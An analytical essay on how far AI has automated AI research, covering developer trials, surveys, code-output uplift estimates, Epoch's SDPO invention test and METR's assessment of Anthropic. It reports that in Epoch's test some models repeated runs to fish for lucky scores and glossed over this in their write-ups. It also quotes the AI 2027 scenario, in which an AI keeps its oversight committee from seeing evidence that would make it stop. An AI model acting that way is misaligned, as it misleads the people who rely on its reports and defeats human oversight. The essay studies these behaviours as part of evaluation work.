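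Lin and colleagues collected 89,575 statements in which authors listed their contributions to a paper. Scientists helped conceive the research 63% of the time when they worked with a team in their own city, but only 51% of the time when the same scientists worked remotely. Their chance of performing the experiments hardly changed, from 42% to 43%. Remote teams were also less likely to involve their least established members in planning. In those teams, two authors had a 33% chance of having conceived the research together if they had similar citation counts, and a 23% chance if one had ten thousand times as many citations as the other. There was no such drop in teams based in one city.

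Distance may not have caused this. Scientists may look for distant partners mainly after they have a plan and need someone to carry out part of it. In Axios' *Remote collaborators don't generate as many breakthrough scientific ideas* (2023), the sociologist Erin Leahey suggests that data analysis suits remote teams because they can split it into small separate tasks.

Frey also co-wrote *Disrupting Science* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022), which found that the harm from distance has disappeared. The study covered more than ten million research teams in eleven fields and compared teams' work before and after their members moved apart. For most of the period from 1961 to 2020, moving apart led to fewer breakthroughs, but from the 2010s the effect faded and even became a benefit. Better tools such as video calls are one possible explanation. In the University of Oxford's *Long-distance collaboration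 makes scientific breakthroughs more likely*, Frey emphasizes the exchange of ideas between institutions. If either explanation is right, distance itself was never the obstacle. Both studies also cover science in general, and Lin and colleagues count a team as local if its members are in the same city, even if they never share a room.

Longqi Yang and colleagues followed about 61,000 Microsoft employees in the United States from December 2019 to June 2020, as the company had nearly everyone start working from home. Scimex's *How has working from home changed the workplace?* reports that the employees' networks became more siloed and that they spent less time in scheduled meetings and other live conversation. *Governing relational opportunity in hybrid work*, a 2026 review, adds that they had fewer connections across departments even though they still communicated a great deal online. This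 could matter at an AI company, where the team preparing training data needs to know what the team testing the last model has found. But Yang and colleagues measured who talked to whom, and a siloed researcher may still do good research.

People can also pass on know-how without an office. According to *Experienced teammates increase productivity in remote work*, new employees at a fully remote Japanese company got more done when their teammates had been there a long time, probably because long-serving colleagues know who knows what. Having highly productive teammates or exchanging more messages didn't help in the same way.

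An AI company's office policy is weak evidence of whether its research can be done remotely on a screen. Managers may want people in the building to protect secrets or train new staff. Even if they are right that people do better research face to face, that doesn't mean AIs would.

### Distance between copies

*Employee innovation during office work, work from home and hybrid work* gives two reasons why people at home might have worse ideas. Communication takes more effort, so they may communicate less on joint work, and they almost never meet colleagues by chance. Lin and colleagues add that a new idea is hard to put into words before anyone has worked it out, so a team that rarely meets has trouble developing it.

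Copies of one AI model have much less trouble with this. They start with the same background knowledge, and a company can let every copy read the complete record of any other copy's work. Epoch AI suggests that they might not need to write memos for one another. In *AI 2027*, as quoted by Second Thoughts, 400,000 copies of Agent-5 share a "global memory bank" and work as "a near-perfect hive mind".

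Copies that are allowed to read everything won't necessarily have read it, though. If a thousand copies each write a hundred pages a day, every copy has 100,000 new pages to read by the next morning. They will need summaries, and someone has to decide what goes into them, so silos could form again for much the same reason as among people. Copies also have less to learn from one another than people do. If Frey is right that distant teams now do well because they combine ideas from different institutions, a thousand copies with the same training miss out on that benefit. Kokotajlo and Lifland reduced their multipliers for shared blind spots for the same reason.

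So the studies of human teams are weak evidence about a company whose researchers are all AI. They may be better evidence about the earlier stage, when people still choose the research and AI does the coding. If people make decisions in conversations the AI never sees, the AI, much like a distant coauthor, can run the experiments but is poorly placed to help conceive them. A company can reduce this problem by recording meetings or moving discussions into writing, so it looks more like a delay than a permanent barrier.

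### Remote work with very little clicking

An AI can do some remote jobs without being good at using a screen the way people do. A remote bookkeeper has to click through a client's accounting software, read scanned receipts and join video calls. AI research mostly involves reading and writing text, including code, the commands that start experiments and the logs they produce. Instead of looking at a graph of a model's progress during training, an AI can read the numbers behind it. If an internal tool has only buttons and menus, the company can add text commands, while an outside bookkeeper can't ask every client to do that.

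Toner and colleagues describe a disagreement about why AI models have had trouble using a mouse and keyboard. People who expect slow progress may see the trouble as a sign of limited general intelligence, while people who expect fast progress may blame the software that connects the models to the computer. For AI research, it may not matter much who is right, because an agent could do most of the job without using a mouse.

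Epoch AI's essay on broad automation reaches a different conclusion about research in general. It used GPT-4.5 to sort the tasks of twelve research occupations by whether they needed only abstract reasoning, advanced computer use or physical presence. It concludes that full automation would require AI to use graphical software, coordinate with human teams, manage long projects and handle physical equipment, so many routine jobs would be automated before research jobs. This is persuasive for medicine, but in AI research nearly all the physical equipment is in the data center and graphical software is mostly optional, so the main difficulties are managing long projects and coordinating with human teams.

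The 2025 essay *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* argues that every serious competitor in AI is trying to automate AI research before anything else, and that coding agents were basically the only competent agents available that year. Progress at clicking through websites is therefore poor evidence of how close a model is to automating AI research.

### What would slow a company of AI researchers

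Under Amdahl's law, the possible speed-up depends on how much of the work people must still do. *AI's most important number has never been measured* points out that published estimates of this share are based on how people spend their time now, so they may be far higher than the work requires. In AI research, for example, much of the talking that Owen's interviewees described exists because the company employs many people who each know only part of what is happening. If AI did all the research, nobody would have to recruit researchers, find them desks or update them after a vacation.

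Decisions that people insist on making would remain. Suppose that in the course of what would normally be a year's progress, managers have to approve five major steps, such as a large training run, and that each approval takes three days while the research waits. At human speed, fifteen days a year is a minor nuisance. For a company on AI 2027's ladder, it becomes the main limit:

| Speed-up while research is running | Days for a year's normal progress | Speed-up with 15 days of waiting |
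|---|---|---|
| 5 | 73 | 4.1 |
| 25 | 15 | 12 |
| 250 | 1.5 | 22 |
| 2,000 | 0.2 | 24 |

The company could work on something else while it waits, or let AI make the decisions. AI might also get better at winning approval. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 learns from the company's Slack messages and emails to handle office politics better than any group of people, and it ensures that the oversight committee never sees the kind of evidence that would make the committee stop. Human approval would then be quick but would provide little protection.

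Data centers need people on site, but routine repairs would probably slow research very little. Chip failures depend on calendar time, so a company that does research faster loses fewer chips per discovery. If 0.2% of the chips failed each week and nobody fixed any, a company working at human speed would lose about a tenth of them while making a year's progress. A company working 25 times faster would make the same progress in about two weeks and lose about 0.4%. Software can usually route work around a few broken machines until a technician arrives. A power or cooling failure is more serious because it can stop every experiment at once, and repairs such as replacing a burnt-out transformer can't be done remotely.

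Some kinds of AI research need more data from people than others. AI models can improve at coding and mathematics by training on problems that a program can check. Toner and colleagues report that AI models already do much of the filtering and grading that once took human judgment, and that an employee of one frontier company used AI tools to generate about a thousand training environments. But a company that wants to know whether people learn more from a new AI tutor has to wait while they use it. The need for data from people is a bigger obstacle to artificial superintelligence than to a superhuman AI researcher, which only has to be good at AI research.

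Making chips, building data centers, connecting them to the grid and raising the money are slow physical and commercial tasks, but they limit only how fast the company's computing power can grow. Epoch AI argues that AI could speed up the supply of chips only if companies used it throughout the semiconductor industry, and probably in many of that industry's suppliers. AI 2027's multipliers already assume a roughly fixed stock of chips, so a two-year wait for a new data center wouldn't lower them. The wait would matter a great deal, however, if research turned out to need many more experiments than the existing chips can run.

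## 2025 to 2026: what AI did in real research work and in tests

In AI 2027's ladder, AI takes over the coding in AI research before it can choose what to research. By late 2026 there was a good deal of evidence about AI's ability to code and some about its ability to choose research. Researchers had run trials with software developers and surveyed technical workers, AI companies had published figures on how much of their work AI did, and a few groups had given AI models research problems to solve alone.

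### Trials with software developers

In the first half of 2025, METR ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster.

That result applies to the tools of early 2025. METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and collected data on more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time and the new ones 4% less, or coding uplifts of about 1.2 and 1.04. Both confidence intervals include no change.

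METR considers both figures too low, because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some declined to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks by hand, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

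A trial can miss most of the benefit of AI if developers leave out a few tasks. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take five hours each by hand and four with AI, and two that take 20 hours each by hand and two with AI. All ten take 80 hours by hand and 36 with AI, an uplift of 2.2. If the developer submits only the first eight, the totals are 40 hours and 32, and the measured uplift is 1.25. METR argues that the bias is limited because it affects only a minority of developers and tasks, but in this example two of the ten tasks account for 36 of the 44 hours saved.

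Developers' hours had also become hard to count, because those who used AI agents often worked on something else while an agent was running. METR believes AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

### What technical workers report

A survey lets people keep using AI, but they have to imagine what they would have achieved without it. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers and asked separately about speed and value. One value question asked how many months they would have needed to deliver equally valuable work without AI, and another asked how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. The median speed gain was threefold, and the median value gain was between 1.4-fold and twofold, depending on the wording.

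One likely reason for the gap is that people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. METR gives the example of an interactive dashboard for a researcher's data. If building one takes ten hours by hand and one hour with AI, the speed-up is tenfold, but the researcher might never have thought it worth ten hours. *My picture of the present in AI* gives the same reason for doubting high estimates. The value question is more relevant to the ladder, because the ladder's multipliers measure progress.

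Even the value answers may be too high. METR's staff, who know about the overconfident developers of 2025, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. The sample is also far from random, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

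Respondents estimated their value gain at 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and predicted 2.5 for March 2027. The AI Futures Project extrapolates uplift minus 1, which went from 0.3 to 1 in the first year, doubling about every seven months. Kokotajlo assumed a doubling time of five months. The respondents expected growth to slow considerably, since the predicted rise from 1 to 1.5 in the following year implies a doubling time of about 20 months. They may be no better at predicting their productivity than at measuring it, and most of them don't work at a frontier company.

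Anthropic's staff reported much faster growth, from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives an intermediate median of 2 for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The surveys for the Opus models had fewer than 20 respondents, while the 4 came from a Slack poll of 130 people about Mythos Preview. METR guesses that Anthropic's staff were reporting gains in speed, not value. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, about Anthropic's February risk report, METR also pointed out that it is hard to get calibrated answers from this kind of survey.

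### From lines of code to uplift

Records of merged code don't depend on anyone's memory. Kwa derived a labor uplift of about 2.8 from Anthropic's eightfold increase in merged code, and also checked whether the result depends on how well extra code substitutes for the rest of a researcher's work. The table assumes that people used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps only with code.

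| How well code replaces other work | Coding speed-up needed for eight times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Labor uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly (σ = 0.5) | 23× | 17% | 2.75× |
| Moderately (σ = 1) | 8× | 50% | 2.83× |
| Well (σ = 2) | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91× |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, people spend less time coding as it gets faster and use the saved hours for other work. Eightfold growth in output then requires coding to have become about 23 times as fast. If code is a good substitute, people spend most of the day coding, and a much smaller speed-up is enough. The uplift is nearly the same in all three cases.

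Kwa's estimate of the uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI speeds up critical code less than routine code. It falls further if AI writes more lines to do the same thing. In METR's first trial, developers wrote an estimated 1.83 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, with a range of 1.2 to 2.6. Adjusting for this reduces the eightfold increase in code output to 4.4 and the uplift to about 2. Kwa doubts that longer code explains much of the later growth, because AI was already writing most of the code when output was only 2.5 times the old level. His central estimate of the uplift is about 2.5.

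The rows agree only by coincidence. The answer to the substitution question doesn't affect the result when code output has grown by a factor of about 7.4 (the number *e* squared), which is close to the eight used here. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. With 45 in place of 8, Kwa's equations give an uplift of about 3.7 in the first row, 6.7 in the second and 12 in the third, and the first row would require coding to be roughly 550 times as fast.

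An uplift of 6.7 or 12 is hard to believe when staff had reported 4 in the spring. More likely, much of the additional code is worth little. Redwood Research had expected this, and guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even when AI wrote 90% of the code. A commenter on its blog objected that good developers take responsibility for what they merge, so the quality of merged code would have to have dropped sharply. But code can work well and still add a feature that few people needed.

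Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic considered its research significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast, which is a more cautious assessment than the code figures might suggest.

### How much of the research AI leads

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* compares Claude's progress toward more independent work to an employee's career. A new employee carries out tasks that someone else has specified, such as fixing a broken export button. Later the employee is given a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and works out how to reach it. The most senior people decide which problems are worth working on.

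The share of code that AI writes is weak evidence about the later stages, because Claude can write every line of a project that a person designed. This share was above 80% in May 2026 and, according to the securities filing, above 90% in September. Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading a project is presumably closest to the middle stage, in which someone else still sets the goal.

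In the late summer of 2026, Claude wrote nearly all of the code but led only about 26% of the work. This is the order the ladder predicts, but the 26% needs some caution because Anthropic used ratings from its own models. In Hong's tests at Epoch AI, models preferred their own output to better work by people, and a model that overrates AI work might also overrate how much of a project AI led. The rise from under 1% is harder to explain by this bias, unless the bias grew over those six months.

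According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic also compared Claude's judgment with its researchers' by having Claude choose the next step at difficult moments from real research sessions. Claude matched the researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The article also describes the test as picking a *better* step than the researcher, which is a much higher standard. Claude improved quickly by either standard, but people may choose worst at difficult moments, and choosing the next step in a project is easier than choosing the project.

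Todd reports that only one of 18 Anthropic researchers surveyed that spring considered Claude Mythos Preview a drop-in replacement for an entry-level research scientist or engineer. Four more thought it had an even chance of becoming one after three months of work on the software around it. No one had thought this possible for Opus 4.6.

OpenAI has set dates for two similar goals: an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Jakub Pachocki says GPT-6 Astra meets the first goal. An automated researcher would be close to the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which arrives in August 2027 in the AI 2027 scenario, seven months before OpenAI's date.

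Data from inside AI companies suggest that AI still struggles with long projects. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time in internal research with the length METR's benchmark trend predicts for the same models. The predicted length is 33 times the actual length for OpenAI and 41 times for Google. If the ratio of 33 stayed constant, real work would lag the benchmark by about five doublings, or 20 months at four months per doubling. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend from June to October, so the lag was increasing, but four months of data are too few to tell whether this will last.

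### Epoch AI's test of invention

In October 2026 Epoch AI tested whether AI could carry out a research project from idea to result (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, tried to invent a new method for training a language model after its main training run. Epoch compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human-invented method in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on a graphics chip, a strong existing method to beat, and no internet access.

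On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. But it made training much slower, and part of the gain came from something the task's rules didn't allow. Accounting for both lowers the figure to 15%, and that gain apparently came from methods Sol already knew. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and benefiting from random variation. If scores typically vary by one point from run to run, the best of ten runs of a useless method will score about a point and a half above the average. Both models knew this, and Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model that happened to score well). Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's omitted them. Both write-ups also made familiar ideas sound new.

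A company that relied on these models would therefore have to check every result by hand, which would use up the time of the people AI is supposed to free.

Owen and Bye set a high bar by comparing the models with a paper that had already succeeded. Most human attempts to invent a training method presumably fail too, so a typical researcher with the same chips might also have achieved well under 100%. The test also covers only one invention, and another might have given quite different percentages.

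Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably learned about SDPO in training, so for them the test was more about carrying out a known idea. Astra got the best score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning where the method came from. Fable 5.1 also tried to build it but gave up after several experiments went badly. Owen and Bye also gave Fable 5 the SDPO paper. None of the three models matched the original result.

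### Unpublished questions and METR's new tasks

Kirgis and colleagues had tried something similar in July 2026, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, giving agents two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two questions are too few for a success rate, but the original authors were unusually well placed to judge because they had worked on the same questions.

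METR's time horizon tests had become too easy for the best models. Cotra's January 2026 forecast, described in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), was that AI would complete 24-hour software tasks half the time by the end of the year. The best model at the time could do this for tasks of about five hours. By early March, Opus 4.6 had reached about twelve hours, and Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative. But METR had so few tasks of that length that the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

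On November 20, METR published an update with much longer tasks and some that require judgment. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present it in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but that models were weaker at judgment than at coding. In one task, models designed new tests of AI for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. In another, they graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

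METR's staff design such tests professionally, so their standard was demanding. It is also the right standard for the ladder, which compares AI with the best researchers rather than average ones. Grading philosophy is much further from AI research, but as with choosing a research direction, no program can check the answer.

### Poor taste and poor execution

Some of the failures in these tests were failures of research taste, some were failures of execution, and some fit neither description.

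| Failure | Example | Probable cause |
|---|---|---|
| No useful new idea | The tests that models designed for METR | Taste |
| A known method doesn't work | Fable 5 with the SDPO paper in hand | Mostly execution |
| A badly configured experiment | GPT-6 Astra giving models too few tokens in Epoch AI's pilot experiment | Execution |
| Giving up too early | Fable 5.1 abandoning SDPO | Either |
| Overstating a result | Sol and Fable 5 repeating runs for a lucky score | Unreliable reporting |

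The models that knew about SDPO provide the best way to tell taste from execution. They still didn't match the human result, so a shortage of ideas isn't enough to explain why the others failed, and even an AI with excellent ideas would have fallen short on this task. This is some evidence against the simplest version of the ladder, in which implementation is nearly finished and only taste is missing.

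Execution can also be poor when the code runs without errors. A March 2026 summary in METR's *Notes* reports that open-source maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark. Avoiding these rejections depends on judgment about what belongs in a project, which fits Kwa's view that coding skill and early research taste are continuous.

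Unreliable reporting is a separate problem. Fable 5 correctly interpreted its repeated runs as proving nothing, but its write-up gave a misleading impression. Better taste or coding would not necessarily fix that. The ladder does not account for this failure separately, although Halstead's forecast allows that reliability and honesty could become bottlenecks.

### Coding first, or checkable work first?

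At Anthropic, AI took over most of the coding while people still led most of the research, as AI 2027 predicted. But no AI has met the definition of a superhuman coder or a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), so nobody yet knows how far apart the two milestones will be.

The same evidence fits a different ordering, in which AI first learns work that a program can check, whether or not it is coding. Epoch AI found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where companies can automatically reward correct answers in training. On this view, AI should do well at research problems with a reliable score. In Jaffe and Sherburn's TasteVal, where every problem had a fixed measure of success, Claude Opus 5.5 showed better taste than the best human expert. When METR asked for a new test with no fixed measure of success, the models produced nothing useful. Both tasks require research judgment,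 and coding skill can't explain the difference because a separate AI wrote the code in TasteVal.

The apparent order may also partly reflect what people have chosen to measure. Chan and colleagues point out that existing benchmarks mainly cover software engineering rather than generating and prioritizing ideas. Better tests of judgment appeared only in 2026, so few earlier results are available for comparison.

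If coding comes first and taste follows as a separate skill, a company could have a fully automated coding staff for a year or more while people choose every project. If checkable work comes first instead, AI would take over early the large parts of research that a company can score, while people would still be needed for some of the coding. Anthropic's rise from less than 1% to 26% in six months suggests that a long wait between coding and leading projects is unlikely, at least when somebody else has set the project's goal. The rise is much weaker evidence of when AI will be able to set the goal.

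## November 2026: a measured acceleration and new forecasts

By August 2026 Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development work, but that figure doesn't show whether the company's models were improving faster. The pace might hardly have changed if AI mostly added experiments of little value, or if the extra experiments had to wait for chips. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic investigating this, and on November 5 it published the first outside measurement of such a speed-up at a frontier company.

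### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Between August 12 and October 29, METR had a small team at Anthropic whose combined hours came to roughly 2.5 full-time jobs. The team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR was not paid but received free AI use, which it used mostly for data analysis. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that the evaluators relied on records and interviews and never asked to try the unreleased models.

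The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). To place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones, METR used the date when most Anthropic employees got access. This date suits the question because a model can help with research long before customers can use it. METR then compared the pace since October 2025 with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025.

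| Analysis | Recent pace compared with the earlier one |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analyzing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

Anthropic is progressing at 1.9 times its old rate, so it now makes about as much progress in one year as it used to make in two. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter dprkay (2026) redraws METR's chart and puts the recent trend at 29 points a year, which means the earlier trend was about 15 points a year.

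The 95% interval understates the real uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only errors in each model's score, not uncertainty about which models to include. A combined index also depends on an assumption about how far apart easy and hard tasks are. The harder the hardest tasks are relative to the rest, the more a model has improved when it starts solving them. Changing this assumption moves the estimate between 1.1 and 2.9, and METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

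METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. If the earlier scores were too low, 1.9 exaggerates the change.

The overall judgment of "about twice" also draws on interviews and internal data, and not everyone on the team agreed with it. It applies only to well-specified tasks with gradable results. METR is uncertain how well gains on such tasks carry over to the rest of the world. Anthropic's benchmarks have few questions left that the best models get wrong.

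### The evidence that Anthropic removed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins with a warning that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redactions include key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder in charge of its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

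METR writes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own staff nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), however, takes METR to be implying that this evidence makes the case stronger. The public has to trust METR's judgment without knowing how close the decision was.

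METR disclosed some reasons for caution about the process. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic canceled a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR also noted that it could lose access to companies in the future if it criticized redactions.

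### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%, though other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff had no consensus. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and now they try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

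METR found that AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though some of Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life".

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. The slope of the industry-wide ECI trend roughly doubled in 2024, when the first reasoning models arrived. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Nearly all of that acceleration came from OpenAI, while the slope of Anthropic's trend didn't change until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. Perhaps Anthropic benefited from large-scale reasoning training a year after OpenAI did. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. An April 2026 analysis by Epoch AI had found acceleration in three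 of four capability measures and had also attributed it to reasoning models.

METR's view of late 2025 is compatible with this, so the disagreement is about why Anthropic was still going twice as fast a year later. OpenAI's trend stayed roughly straight at its new, steeper slope, so a lasting increase in pace doesn't require AI to be doing the research. METR's reasons for its 80% figure are mostly redacted. They may be good, but the public evidence isn't enough to decide between the two explanations.

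A single jump could also make a trend look steeper than it is. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released to selected organizations in April 2026, scored far above earlier models. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* analyzed that jump and suggested that it might be temporary if Mythos had received unusually large amounts of compute, and that scores might look too high if Anthropic optimizes for its internal benchmarks. METR's finding about training compute counts against the suggestion that the jump was temporary. Mowshowitz adds that the public models alone could still suggest a single step at Mythos, but that the unreleased models make this view hard to maintain. Including the unreleased models also raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

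The trend may combine a jump with faster growth. In dprkay's version of the chart, a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate fits quite well. That would still be a large acceleration, though well below a doubling of the growth rate.

### Anthropic's own threshold

Whether progress has doubled matters to Anthropic because its Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". In the version that took effect in July 2026, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarizes it, the company meets the threshold under two conditions:

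- It observes or expects overall capabilities to advance twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
- The doubling is plausibly due to AI automating the research and not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

In August, Anthropic's public risk report put the speed-up below a factor of two. METR saw the private version, whose central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but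 said those models might already have crossed the early warning threshold.

By early November Anthropic had told investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. The numbers are close enough that the answer depends on how the threshold is worded. METR's central judgment is enough if total progress has to double and AI only has to be the plausible main cause. It probably isn't enough if AI alone has to double the pace, because AI's 80% share of the increase would give a factor of about 1.7 or 1.8.

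The result also depends on the baseline. Anthropic's policy uses the *fastest* sustained rate before AI helped much, while METR uses the rate from March 2024 to October 2025, which may have been unusually slow for Anthropic. If an earlier period was 20% faster, METR's 1.9 becomes about 1.6. A company therefore has a lot of room to decide when it has crossed the threshold, even though the threshold sounds like a simple doubling.

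### From doubled progress to ten times the labor

To double the pace of all AI progress, researchers must be sped up by much more than a factor of two. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence, estimates how much more.

Cotra first assumes that training compute keeps growing at its old rate, so software must supply all of the acceleration. If software normally accounts for half of progress, it has to improve three times as fast to double the total (½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2). If it accounts for two thirds, 2.5 times as fast is enough. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the speed-up and AI's part in it are both uncertain.

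The next assumption is that research labor and experiment compute matter about equally and combine in a Cobb-Douglas formula, so software progress is proportional to the square root of labor times the square root of experiment compute. If compute grows as before, labor has to rise by the square of the software speed-up, which gives a labor uplift between 4 and 9.

Cotra then accounts for discoveries getting harder to find, which growth in staff and chips used to offset. When the pace of progress doubles, the easy discoveries run out sooner, but Anthropic can't hire much faster than before, so AI's contribution has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Since progress had already been faster for months, Cotra estimates a labor uplift of perhaps 10, and stresses that it could be substantially more or less.

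As with other estimates of labor uplift, an uplift of 10 means staff who do everything ten times as fast, not ten times as many staff. Cotra doubts that hiring any number of people could have sped up Anthropic's research this much.

The squaring step is the most fragile part. It assumes that the software multiplier equals labor uplift raised to the power 0.5, but Redwood Research considered exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 plausible. Making software progress 2.5 times as fast requires a labor uplift of about 4 if the exponent is 0.7 and about 21 if it is 0.3, before accounting for discoveries becoming harder.

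The result also depends heavily on which of METR's figures is right. The table assumes that AI causes 80% of the increase, that software accounts for half to two thirds of normal progress, and that Cotra's square root holds.

| Total acceleration | AI's part | Software progress | Labor uplift before discoveries get harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.5 to 1.6 | 2.2 to 2.7 |
| 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.1 to 2.4 | 4.3 to 6 |
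| 3 | 2.6 | 3.4 to 4.2 | 12 to 18 |

Cotra notes that an uplift of 10 is surprisingly close to the speed-up of about 12 that Anthropic's staff reported in October. But the staff gave their estimates through emoji reactions to informal Slack polls, which METR treats as very loose evidence. Technical workers in METR's spring survey also reported much larger gains in speed than in the value of their work, and if the same is true at Anthropic, the two figures are close partly by chance.

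### What stage of AI 2027 this resembles

AI 2027's multipliers measure software progress with computing power fixed, so METR's 1.9, which includes training compute, is not directly comparable with the multiplier of 5 for the superhuman coder (SC). The comparable figure is the table's 2.1 to 2.4, or up to 3 if AI caused a full doubling.

In the scenario, OpenBrain reaches this level in January 2027, when Agent-1 doubles the pace of algorithmic progress, Agent-2 triples it, and people still choose the projects. METR describes AI at Anthropic as mainly helping people do research, which fits that stage better than March 2027, when the superhuman coder arrives and the multiplier reaches 4.

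But a speed-up doesn't show which milestone an AI has reached, because different abilities can produce the same speed-up. A company where AI does all the coding and people choose every experiment could have a multiplier of 2.3. So could a company where AI codes badly but picks experiments that teach the company 2.3 times as much, though only the first would have automated its coding. The speed-up also depends on the company, since the same AI would help less at one with fewer chips for experiments.

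The milestones' multipliers are also uncertain. AI 2027's method has weaknesses, so the true multiplier for a superhuman coder (SC) could be about 2 instead of 5. In that case, Anthropic's multiplier could be what an SC produces. Direct evidence of what AI could and couldn't do on its own is therefore a better guide to which milestone has been reached than the multiplier is.

### OpenAI's pretraining record

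Later in November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's base models, partly to propose loss as a basis for shared limits on AI development. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen, so a lower loss is better.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity, a related measure, is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between at each step. If the losses use natural logarithms, perplexity fell about 2% a year before February 2026 and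 about 14% a year afterward.

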